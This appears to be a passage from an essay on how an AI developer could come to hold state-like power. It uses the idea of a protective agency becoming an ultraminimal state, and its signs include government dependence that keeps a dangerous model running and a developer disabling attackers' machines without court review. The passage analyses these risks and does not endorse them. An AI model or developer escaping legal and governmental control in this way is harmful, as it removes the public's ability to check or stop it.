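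Another sign would be that other institutions adopt the developer's judgement as their own. Insurers might refuse to cover firms without its approval, or banks might refuse to connect to them. A company that lost its access would then lose its trade too, even though each insurer and bank had acted within its rights. This would be more worrying if the developer's staff still decided every appeal, and less worrying if courts or regulators often reversed its decisions and the developer complied.

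A change in how governments behave would be harder to interpret. An official who decides not to suspend a model may think it is safe. But if officials said a model was dangerous and left it running because too much depended on it, their legal authority would have little practical effect. A government can test for this dependence before an emergency by checking how long its hospitals, banks and ministries could manage without a given supplier. It can also check whether its own experts can evaluate the developer's claims. In 2026, American and British government evaluators still had some means of doing so, because OpenAI had given them access to one of its restricted cyber models.

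The strongest evidence would be a developer using force on people who never became its customers. For example, it might disable the machines of strangers it had identified as attackers by its own methods, without a warrant or court review. It would be acting as a licensed guard if the police could stop it but chose not to. Once the police could no longer stop it, the developer would have imposed the ban that turns a protective agency into an ultraminimal state.
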